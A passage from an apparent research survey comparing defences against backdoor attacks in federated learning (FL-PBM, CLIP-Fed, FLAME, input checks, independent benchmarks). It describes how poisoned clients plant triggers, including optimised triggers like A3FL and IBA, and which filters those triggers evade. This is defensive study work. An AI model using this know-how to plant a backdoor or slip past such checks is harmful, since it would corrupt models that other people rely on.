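| Belgian, IID | One | near 0% | near 0% | over 97% (round 100) |
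| Belgian, IID | Several | near 0% | near 0% | over 96% |
| Belgian, non-IID | One | under 40% | 0% | 89% |
| Belgian, non-IID | Several | under 10% | near 0% | about 86% |

Without a defence, attack success was usually above 90%. With RDFL, a server-side defence that combines clustering, clipping and noise, attack success was still 20% to 30% on the German signs with IID data after 100 rounds. With non-IID data and one trigger, RDFL's accuracy was only about 32%, so it may have been poorly tuned for this task.

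The tests include no ablation, so we can't tell whether the benign trigger or the blurring contributes anything. The deletion step may also rely on something other than the trigger. LeNet-5, the network in these tests, normally takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the triangle covers about 15 of those 1,024 pixels. A poisoned image with a false label shows a different sign from the others in its class, which is probably easier to detect than the triangle. A clean-label attack, which leaves the labels correct, would remove that clue.

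Treating the smaller group as suspicious works only if most images in each class are clean. If a client has 150 images per class and poisons 70% of one source class, the target class receives 105 poisoned images and the rule can still work. If the client poisons 70% of two source classes, the target class receives 210 poisoned images, and the program would delete the genuine ones. In the non-IID tests with German signs, clients held only three to six of the ten classes. If a malicious client had no genuine images of the target class, the program would have nothing to compare the poisoned ones with.

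For FL-PBM, "trigger unknown" means that the cleaning program isn't given the pattern, its position or the target class. The blurring still assumes a pattern in a particular part of the image, and every test used the same kind of small triangle. None of the attackers adapted to the method.

The largest assumption is that malicious clients run the cleaning program. Wehbi and colleagues intend it to run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor where the device's owner can't alter the program, but they did not build this setup or measure how long it takes to run. The hardware would have to protect the training too, because a malicious client could otherwise discard the cleaned images and train on the originals. It would also have to prove to the server that the update came from the protected training. This would also prevent model replacement and constrain-and-scale,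 since the attacker could then choose only the data.

### Filtering, then repairing the global model: CLIP-Fed

*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIP-Fed, a defence from the same group as FedAMM. CLIP-Fed filters updates at the server and then repairs the merged model. The filter applies PCA and HDBSCAN to the clients' models and keeps a cluster of at least half the clients, so, like FLAME, it assumes that most clients are honest. The repair is meant to remove any backdoor that gets past the filter.

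The repair uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP represents both as vectors, so a photograph of a frog and the word "frog" end up close together. The server also needs labelled images, which it gets from a generative model using prompts that describe each class in different settings, such as a frog partly hidden by leaves.

The server then tries to imitate the effect of a trigger. It adds a visible block of pixels to an image and splits the original and the altered image into frequency bands, which range from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. It finds the band that differs most between the two, then adds random noise to that band in the training images and leaves their labels unchanged. Training on these images should teach the model to ignore such disturbances.

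In each round, the repair has two parts. The first retrains the layers that extract features from an image. If $v$ is the feature vector of an image of class $c$, the server reduces

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v, e_c)/T)}{\sum_{k \ne c}\exp(\text{sim}(v, e_k)/T)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $e_c$ is CLIP's vector for the correct class, the $e_k$ represent the other classes, and $T$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. This pulls $v$ towards CLIP's vector for the correct class and away from the others. The server does this once with CLIP's image vectors and once with its text vectors.

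The second part is knowledge distillation, which trains the global model to reproduce CLIP's predictions. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{CLIP}}\,\|\,p_{\text{global}}).$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second measures how far the global model's predictions are from CLIP's. If a disturbance makes the global model classify an aeroplane as a bird while CLIP still classifies it correctly, both terms push the global model back towards the correct label.

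### CLIP-Fed's results and ablation

Gai and colleagues used 100 clients with non-IID data. The layer attack in the table poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. Each cell gives attack success, then main-task accuracy.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | FLAME | FEDCPA | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 96.1% / 78.9% | 3.6% / 70.8% | 38.4% / 78.7% | 2.8% / 81.5% |
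| CIFAR-10, distributed patch | 91.7% / 78.2% | 4.2% / 72.8% | 35.1% / 77.6% | 1.9% / 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, layer attack | 14.2% / 79.3% | 2.5% / 72.5% | 1.8% / 78.4% | 0.2% / 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100, fixed patch | 97.1% / 43.1% | 38.0% / 45.1% | 1.2% / 47.7% | 0.4% / 45.5% |

CLIP-Fed had the lowest attack success rate in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded only about two percentage points less often against CLIP-Fed than against FLAME, but CLIP-Fed's accuracy was almost eight points higher. Part of this accuracy gain probably comes from CLIP's pretraining, since CLIP-Fed was often more accurate than plain averaging. The results for the layer attack are less informative because that attack rarely succeeded even without a defence.

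CLIP-Fed also resisted attacks better than FLAME and FEDCPA as the share of malicious clients grew. On a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes, raising that share from 20% to 40% increased the attack success rate from 4.5% to 4.9% for CLIP-Fed, from 5.2% to 10.6% for FLAME and from 5.5% to 96.5% for FEDCPA. Changing how unevenly the data were distributed among clients made little difference to CLIP-Fed. Gai and colleagues explain that uneven data mainly disrupts the filter, while the repair doesn't depend on comparing clients.

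That is a good reason to combine the two stages, but the ablation doesn't test it, because Gai and colleagues removed one part of the repair at a time and always kept the clustering. The CIFAR-10 results follow, again with attack success first.

| Attack | Without feature retraining | Without distillation | Full CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 6.3% / 75.9% | 7.4% / 75.1% | 2.6% / 81.4% |
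| Distributed patch | 3.3% / 76.6% | 4.0% / 75.7% | 2.1% / 81.6% |
| Layer attack | 6.2% / 75.4% | 5.4% / 73.5% | 0.2% / 77.1% |

Both parts of the repair help. CLIP-Fed did worse than FLAME against the fixed patch and the layer attack when either part was missing. The full repair might work just as well without clustering, in which case the server would not need to inspect individual updates.

Here "trigger unknown" means that the server doesn't have the attacker's exact pattern. It uses an example of a visible pixel block to decide where to add noise, so the kind of trigger is partly known. Gai and colleagues varied the patch from one pixel to a 4-by-4 block, and attack success stayed below 5.5%. They call these attacks adaptive, but the attackers changed only the patch size and the share of poisoned data. An attacker who knew the defence might choose a faint tint over the whole image,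 which would lie mostly in other frequency bands.

CLIP must also be accurate on the task. It could help classify images of frogs and aeroplanes, but it would probably be a poor teacher for household network traffic. Where CLIP is a very good teacher, the server might not need federated learning, except to produce a smaller model.

### How secure aggregation hides the evidence

Filters like those in CLIP-Fed and FLAME need to read each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. In one version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have values of 0.9, 1.1 and 9.0 for one weight. After masking, they might send 15.9, −31.9 and 27.0. The server gets the correct total of 11.0, but it can't tell that one client's value was 9.0, so it can't clip that client's update or compare it with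 the others.

Without the masking, the server knows which client sent each update and may be able to infer whether a particular record was in that client's data, or what share of the data belongs to a certain class. The merged model reveals less because it mixes many clients' contributions.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates, which protects attackers as well as honest clients. Clients can still clean their data before training, and the server can still repair the merged model. To keep filtering updates as well, the server needs a way to calculate distances between updates without reading them.

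### FLAME's filters on hidden updates

Nguyen and colleagues do this with two servers, A and B. Each client splits every weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true value and sends one to each server. A weight of 0.7, for example, might become 5.2 and −4.5. Neither server can recover the weight from its own share, but together they can calculate with it:

1. The servers jointly compute the cosine distance between every pair of models, and each receives only a share of the result.
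2. They cluster the models without revealing the distances, then reveal which clients they accept.
3. They compute the update lengths and their median, and clip the accepted models.
4. They add up the clipped models. Server B sends its share of the total to server A, which reconstructs it, takes the average and adds the noise.

Addition is easy with shares because each server adds the numbers it holds, but multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages. For steps such as division, square roots and clustering, the servers use garbled circuits, a technique in which one server encrypts a whole calculation and the other carries it out without learning the inputs.

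HDBSCAN would need too much computation in this form, so the servers use the simpler DBSCAN. They adjust its distance setting until one cluster contains exactly $n/2 + 1$ clients. With 100 clients, they exclude 49 in every round, even when nobody attacks. In the main tests, this excluded all the attackers but also 39 honest clients on Reddit posts, 29 on CIFAR-10 and 24 on device traffic. Attack success was 0% on all three, and average accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ordinary version's.

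This 2021 protocol sets the clipping bound to the median length of the accepted updates only, whereas the later FLAME algorithm takes the median over all clients' updates. The difference could matter in an attack like the model-alignment attack, where the filter kept about two attackers for every honest client. With that majority, the attackers would determine the median and could raise the bound.

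The main drawback of these defences is the time they take. The table shows how long the filters, clipping and averaging took for one round with 100 clients. The totals are the sums of the times for the separate steps.

| Task | Weights in the model | Ordinary version | Private version | Data sent between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device traffic | 507,000 | 2.1 seconds | 15 minutes | 341 GB |
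| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 million | 8.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 756 GB |
| Reddit posts | 20 million | 4.2 minutes | 6.1 hours | 10.2 TB |

For Reddit posts, computing the cosine distances took 93% of the time because there are 4,950 pairs of models to compare. Rounds with fewer clients are much faster. With 50 clients, a CIFAR-10 round took about 13 minutes. The clients also had to send and receive about three times as much data as usual.

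Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because phones are often offline and rounds are already slow. But their Reddit model trains for 5,000 rounds, which would take three and a half years at that speed. The method looks more practical for a few dozen hospitals or for small models. The measurements come from two servers on a fast local network, and servers run by separate companies would probably be farther apart.

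The protocol assumes that both servers follow the rules and don't collude. If they combined their shares, they could read every client's model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that two competing companies could run the servers, with privacy law and their reputations as incentives to behave.

### Checking inputs during use

Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide updates. It lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the server can average models it can't read. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) checks inputs when someone uses the finished model and leaves the updates alone.

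One defence looks for dormant neurons, which respond weakly to clean inputs but strongly to a trigger. It measures their normal activity on a small clean dataset and uses this to set a threshold for each class. Suppose the dormant neurons for "speed limit" never exceed an average activity of 0.05 on clean images. If the model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" and these neurons average 0.9, the defence rejects the prediction.

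Mastour and colleagues report that the check detected 100% of poisoned images in a model with a 99% attack success rate and 90% main-task accuracy. A backdoor that works only half the time could leave a weaker signal and be harder to detect. The share of clean inputs that the check rejects matters as much as its detection rate. If 10 of 10,000 inputs carry a trigger, a check that catches every trigger but rejects 2% of clean inputs would stop all 10 attacks and reject about 200 clean inputs.

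"Trigger unknown" is broader here than in CLIP-Fed, because the thresholds are set from clean data, without any example of a trigger. In principle, the check could also detect a semantic backdoor if the backdoor uses otherwise dormant neurons. An attacker who knew this could try to train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate. The check could also produce false positives on unusual inputs from honest users. For example, if the clean dataset contains no Welsh, a Welsh sentence might activate neurons that seemed dormant.

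The check leaves the backdoor in the model, so it protects only people who run the check alongside the model. Clients in federated learning normally receive the global model and could use it without the check. *FLAIN* (2024) uses the same idea to repair the model itself. After training, it uses an auxiliary dataset to find input neurons with low activity and flips the sign of their weight updates. Every copy of the repaired model is then protected, but the repair may impair any useful function of those neurons.

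### What each stage has to trust

None of these methods avoids trust altogether.

| Stage | Example | What it must trust | Usable when updates are hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client data before training | FL-PBM | Hardware on every client, and a clean majority in each class | Yes |
| Updates at the server | FLAME with two servers | Servers that follow the protocol and don't collude, and an honest majority | Yes, at a high cost |
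| Global model after averaging | CLIP-Fed's repair | CLIP and the generated images | Yes, but not its clustering filter |
| Inputs during use | Mastour and colleagues' check | A small clean dataset, and whoever runs the check | Yes |

The consequences of misplaced trust differ between defences. If FLAME's two servers collude, clients lose their privacy, but the filters still work. An attacker who breaks the trusted hardware on a phone can send any update from it, and has physical access to the phone and plenty of time to try. A flaw in CLIP could spread to the global model and from there to every client. If a few triggered images get into the clean dataset, the threshold for the target class may rise high enough to let the trigger through.

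Clean data is probably the easiest of these to obtain, because a company can often collect and check a few hundred examples itself. It is harder to make those examples representative of clients whose data the company has never seen.

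## Independent tests of single and layered defences

Most results so far come from the defences' own designers, who also chose the attacks, the network and the rival methods. When other researchers later tested many of these defences under a common set-up, FLAME, DeepSight and RFLBAT often did worse than a single simple rule. But the ranking changes with the dataset, how the data is distributed across clients and the training settings, so a ranking from one set-up doesn't reliably predict the ranking in another.

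### Attacks spread over many rounds

Dao and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds without an attack. They ran each defence for 300 rounds so the model could adapt to it, then for 300 more with the attackers taking part. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. The clients' data was non-IID (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$), and malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training images.

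The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. For each weight, the robust learning rate reverses the server's step if too few clients agree on the direction. Multi-Krum was given the number of malicious updates in each round, information that no real server has.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Distributed patch | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
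| None | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |
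| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 16.7% | 46.9% | 93.8% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

Neither the median nor the trimmed mean helped against the fixed patch. Dao and colleagues explain that a lightly poisoned update differs too little from the others for such rules to detect. Krum did far better, though the edge-case attack still succeeded against it about a third of the time.

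FLAME did worse than no defence against the first four attacks. Clipping alone did better than FLAME and DeepSight in all four cases, although both include clipping. FLAME probably did badly because it excluded mostly honest clients. Against the fixed patch, it caught only 11.5% of the attackers, and its precision was 4.1%. Excluding clients at random would have given a precision of about 15%, because rounds with at least one attacker had an average of about 1.5 attackers among ten clients. These figures imply that FLAME excluded about four clients in each such round, which raised the malicious share of those remaining by about half. Four is the most it can exclude from a round of ten, because its cluster must hold at least six.

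BackdoorIndicator's 17.2% against A3FL is less impressive than it looks. Its precision there was 12.9%, roughly what a server would get by excluding everyone.

No robust aggregation rule was reliable against the two optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA. Krum reduced A3FL's success rate by about two-thirds but did not reduce IBA's. The robust learning rate held IBA's success rate to 60.8% on average, but both attacks still reached 100% in at least one round. Even before any client sent a poisoned update, an optimised trigger succeeded against the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time. Unlike the attackers in MESAS's own tests, none of these attackers shaped its updates to pass a particular defence.

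How the defences rank also depends on the measure. The fixed-patch backdoor had nearly the same average success rate under the median as under plain averaging during the attack. After the attack ended, its success rate stayed above 50% for six rounds with the median and 263 with plain averaging. Part of this gap may come from the server's learning rate, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. In a separate test with plain averaging, a rate that low made the backdoor slower to take hold and slower to fade. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

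### Attacks in a single round

Against a single-round attack with scaled-up updates and a fixed patch, the order of the rules is very different.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 0.7% |
| Geometric median | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 0.6% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 100% |

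The trimmed mean, which had failed against the fixed patch over many rounds, stopped this attack on both datasets, but Krum failed on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum picks one of the scaled updates because they lie close to each other, though far from the honest ones. This explanation requires several attackers in the same round. If all ten took part together, as the description suggests, they far exceeded the three that Krum can tolerate among ten clients, but it is then hard to explain how the trimmed mean held the attack to 0.8%. Krum also stopped the attack on FEMNIST, so it doesn't always fail against single-round attacks.

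On these figures, clipping followed by Krum looks like a natural combination, since each stopped a fixed-patch attack that the other did not. Dao and colleagues did not test this combination. They also give no results for FLAME or DeepSight against the single-round attack, where the clipping layers in those defences should help most.

### The same filters on handwriting

FEMNIST has 3,550 clients, each with one person's handwriting, and the server picks 30 per round. The table shows how many attackers each filter caught on the two datasets when the trigger was a fixed patch. The last two columns come from FEMNIST runs without an attack, where plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy.

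| Filter | Attackers caught, CIFAR-10 | Attackers caught, FEMNIST | Honest clients excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 99.1% | 61.3% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 5% | 74.1% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 25.6% | 73.7% |

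DeepSight went from last place to first, and Multi-Krum from first to fourth. Multi-Krum has a zero in the fourth column because the server was given the true number of attackers, which was zero, and so excluded no clients.

Attack success can also be low because the model barely works. With the robust learning rate, four of the five attacks on FEMNIST succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, but the model's accuracy without an attack was 27.9%. Krum kept 68.2% accuracy and stopped the fixed-patch attack, but the edge-case attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

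Faulty code explains some of the disagreement with earlier papers. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's published code allows pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack weakened considerably once they fixed this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculates DeepSight's cluster distances, which makes DeepSight look worse at catching attackers than it is. Dao and colleagues warn that their own implementations may also contain errors, and note that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings.

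### Federations without a server

Decentralised federated learning has no server. Each client exchanges models with a fixed set of neighbours and merges the models it receives with its own, so each client also has to run its own defence. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences in such networks, normally with 20 clients, ten neighbours each and three malicious clients.

The first test ran one attack, Neurotoxin, on smartphone movement data, with and without a server. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a similarity-based filter called SPP held attack success to between 16% and 21%, while clipping, clipping with noise, and DeepSight let it reach up to 84%. Without a server, attack success was close to 100% against SPP, DeepSight, and clipping with noise. Multi-Krum and FLAME worked better but no longer removed the backdoor completely.

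A client in such a network sees only part of the federation. With three attackers among 20 clients and neighbours chosen at random, about one honest client in eight has all three attackers among its ten neighbours. Attackers then make up 30% of its neighbours, compared with 15% of all clients. If the client's defence fails, it passes the backdoor on, and its own model starts to resemble the attackers' models, even though it may use that model as a reference.

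The main tests covered three attacks (Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA) on two datasets (CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs). The next table shows the attack success rate averaged over these six combinations. Each rate in the average is the highest on any honest client's model, so it describes the worst-protected client.

| Defence | IID data | Rank of 13 | Non-IID data | Rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
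| DFL-Dual | 23.7% | 1 | 56.5% | 8 |
| Multi-Krum | 23.8% | 2 | 70.7% | 12 |
| Multi-Metrics | 24.2% | 3 | 66.9% | 11 |
| FLAME | 27.9% | 4 | 44.4% | 4 |
| ABALANCE | 29.0% | 5 | 40.4% | 1 |
| UBAR | 30.0% | 6 | 43.1% | 3 |
| SPP | 33.0% | 7 | 42.7% | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.0% | 8 | 45.3% | 5 |
| DeepSight | 40.1% | 9 | 49.9% | 6 |
| Clipping | 50.2% | 11 | 50.8% | 7 |
| Clipping and noise | 55.6% | 12 | 58.1% | 10 |

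The three best defences on IID data dropped to eighth, twelfth and eleventh place on non-IID data. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute the drop to the defences' assumption that honest updates are similar. DFL-Dual was designed for decentralised networks, but it clusters neighbours' models and so has the same weakness as the two filters borrowed from the centralised setting. Clipping hardly changed, probably because it limits each update without comparing it with the rest.

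FLAME ranked fourth both times and did better than clipping and noise without its filter, the opposite of what one would expect from Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. ABALANCE, which ranked first on non-IID data, is Bouchiha and colleagues' own modification of an earlier defence, so its lead is not an independent result. Gaps of one or two points between neighbouring ranks probably mean little.

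IBA again defeated every defence on CIFAR-10, where the lowest attack success rate under any defence was 67.7%. On traffic signs with IID data, however, six defences held it to 10% or less. The strength of an optimised trigger therefore depends on the dataset as well as the defence.

The shape of the network matters too. With the smartphone data and no defence, peak attack success ranged from 65% in a network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each to 98% in a ring. Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor in all six shapes tested. The trimmed mean suppressed it immediately in five but never recovered in the sixth.

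### More attackers or a split trigger

Many comparisons in earlier sections include a distributed attack, which splits the trigger among the malicious clients. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that researchers have misread what makes this attack strong. The original experiments compared several attackers, each holding one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker holding all of it, so the distributed side also sent more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers.

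Lian and colleagues ran that comparison in 875 training runs. Using more attackers with the whole trigger raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. In a version of the original single-shot experiment, one attacker who poisoned four rounds had a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers who poisoned one round each.

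The term "distributed attack" can mean very different amounts of poison, which distorts comparisons of defences. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round, the malicious clients send 0.4 updates per round on average. If the experimenter forces all four into every round, they send ten times as many. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that use the attack as a test. Four don't report how many clients carry it out, and eight don't say whether those clients are forced into rounds or sampled. A defence may seem to handle distributed attacks better than another only because it faced fewer poisoned updates.

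An attack may be too weak to test a defence. In Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST runs, where attackers joined at random, the distributed patch worked only 0.2% of the time with no defence, and about as often with each defence.

Testing only the whole trigger can also miss a surviving backdoor. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece succeeded at a median of 86% of the whole trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of the 15 papers tested single pieces. When Lian and colleagues repaired such models, no piece kept working after the whole trigger had stopped, but the position of the pieces mattered. With the pieces in the corners of the image, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time after repair with Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger.

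They also ran four defences against the same four attackers on CIFAR-10. The accuracy and the share of malicious updates accepted come from the runs that used the whole trigger.

| Defence | Attack success, whole trigger | Attack success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
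| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 81.5% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 86.6% |

All four defences did better when the trigger was split. FLTrust accepted three times as many malicious updates as FLAME but ended with a lower attack success rate, probably because it gives little weight to updates that disagree with its trusted data. The share of attackers caught is therefore a poor substitute for attack success rate.

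### The training settings of honest clients

Lachnit and Karame found that honest clients' training settings can matter as much as a defence. Without any defence, well-chosen settings cut the lifespan of an A3FL backdoor by 98.6% and its success rate by up to 20.9 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Under FoolsGold, better settings lowered the success rate of Chameleon, an attack designed to last, by up to 59.9 points. They conclude that researchers underrate both FoolsGold and Bulyan.

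A higher learning rate among honest clients limited the attacks whatever rate the attacker chose, so an attacker can't fully undo this protection by changing its own settings. The honest clients do have to agree on their settings, because training failed in four of six cases when each client picked its own at random.

Settings that favour the attacker may push attack success rates near 100% against every defence, which hides the differences between them. A comparison can also mislead if a paper copies a competing defence's published score from an experiment with different settings, because the gap between the scores may have little to do with the defences.

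One test by Bouchiha and colleagues shows how easily the order changes. They varied only the batch size (the number of examples a client uses in each training step) and measured A3FL's success on traffic signs with non-IID data.

| Batch size | No defence | FLAME | ABALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.2% | 51.3% | 57.6% |
| 32 | 58.4% | 36.4% | 7.4% |
| 48 | 53.6% | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 51.0% | 10.4% | 10.3% |

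At the benchmark's default batch size of 32, ABALANCE appears five times better than FLAME. FLAME is slightly ahead at 16, and the two are level at 64. ABALANCE's results vary enough that some of these differences may be due to variation between runs.

The attackers' settings also matter. Dao et al. and Lian et al. both tested FLAME with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten clients per round and the same $\alpha$. FLAME rejected 11.5% of malicious updates in Dao et al.'s test and 78% in Lian et al.'s. Lian et al. had malicious clients train for six passes over their data and honest ones for two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to recognise. The number of attackers and the share of poisoned images also differed between the tests, so the cause isn't certain.

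### One rule that was nearly enough

A small federation can be an easier case. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) simulates four operators that jointly train a network to predict how long an aircraft engine will last and whether it is about to fail. Two operators have engines with one type of fault, and the other two have engines with two types. One operator is malicious, and its backdoor makes the model report a failing engine as healthy.

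With plain averaging, the backdoor worked 94.9% of the time and caused no statistically significant change in ordinary accuracy. Krum alone cut the attack's success rate by 88.5 percentage points, to 6.4%. Mitra and colleagues also tested personalisation, in which each operator keeps its own final layers and shares only the rest. Personalisation alone gave no protection, but adding it to Krum cut attack success by a further 3.6 points, to 2.8%, with a small loss of accuracy.

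Krum's guarantee does not cover this success, because it requires at least five clients to handle one attacker. With four, each update's score depends only on its distance to its nearest neighbour. Two of the three honest operators have the same kind of engines, and their updates are probably the closest pair. If so, Krum picks one of those two every time, and the third honest operator, whose engines resemble the attacker's, contributes nothing.

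The network also has only 30,018 weights. The reasoning that motivated Bulyan holds that an attacker's room for a hidden change grows with the square root of the number of weights, so ResNet-18 would give an attacker roughly 19 times as much room. The malicious operator did not try to evade Krum, and Mitra and colleagues expect an attack confined to a few critical layers would get past it.

### Layered systems against their own parts

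None of these tests compares attack success between a layered system and its own parts when each excludes the same share of honest clients in rounds without an attack. Unless those shares are equal, a filter can appear better simply because it excludes more clients. Krum uses one update per round and discards the other nine, while clipping discards none, so their scores reflect very different losses of honest data.

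In the nearest independent comparison, Lian and colleagues measured attack success of 71.5% with clipping and noise and 27.7% with FLAME, which adds a filter. This suggests that the filter accounted for most of FLAME's protection, but they did not test it alone or report how many honest clients it excluded. Accuracy was also five points lower with FLAME. FLAME's own ablations add clipping and noise to the same filter, which keeps the number of honest clients excluded roughly constant. But they don't include a different single rule that may exclude as many clients as FLAME does. In Dao and colleagues' set-up, for example, Multi-Krum would have to drop about four of the ten clients in every round, as FLAME did, without knowing how many were malicious.
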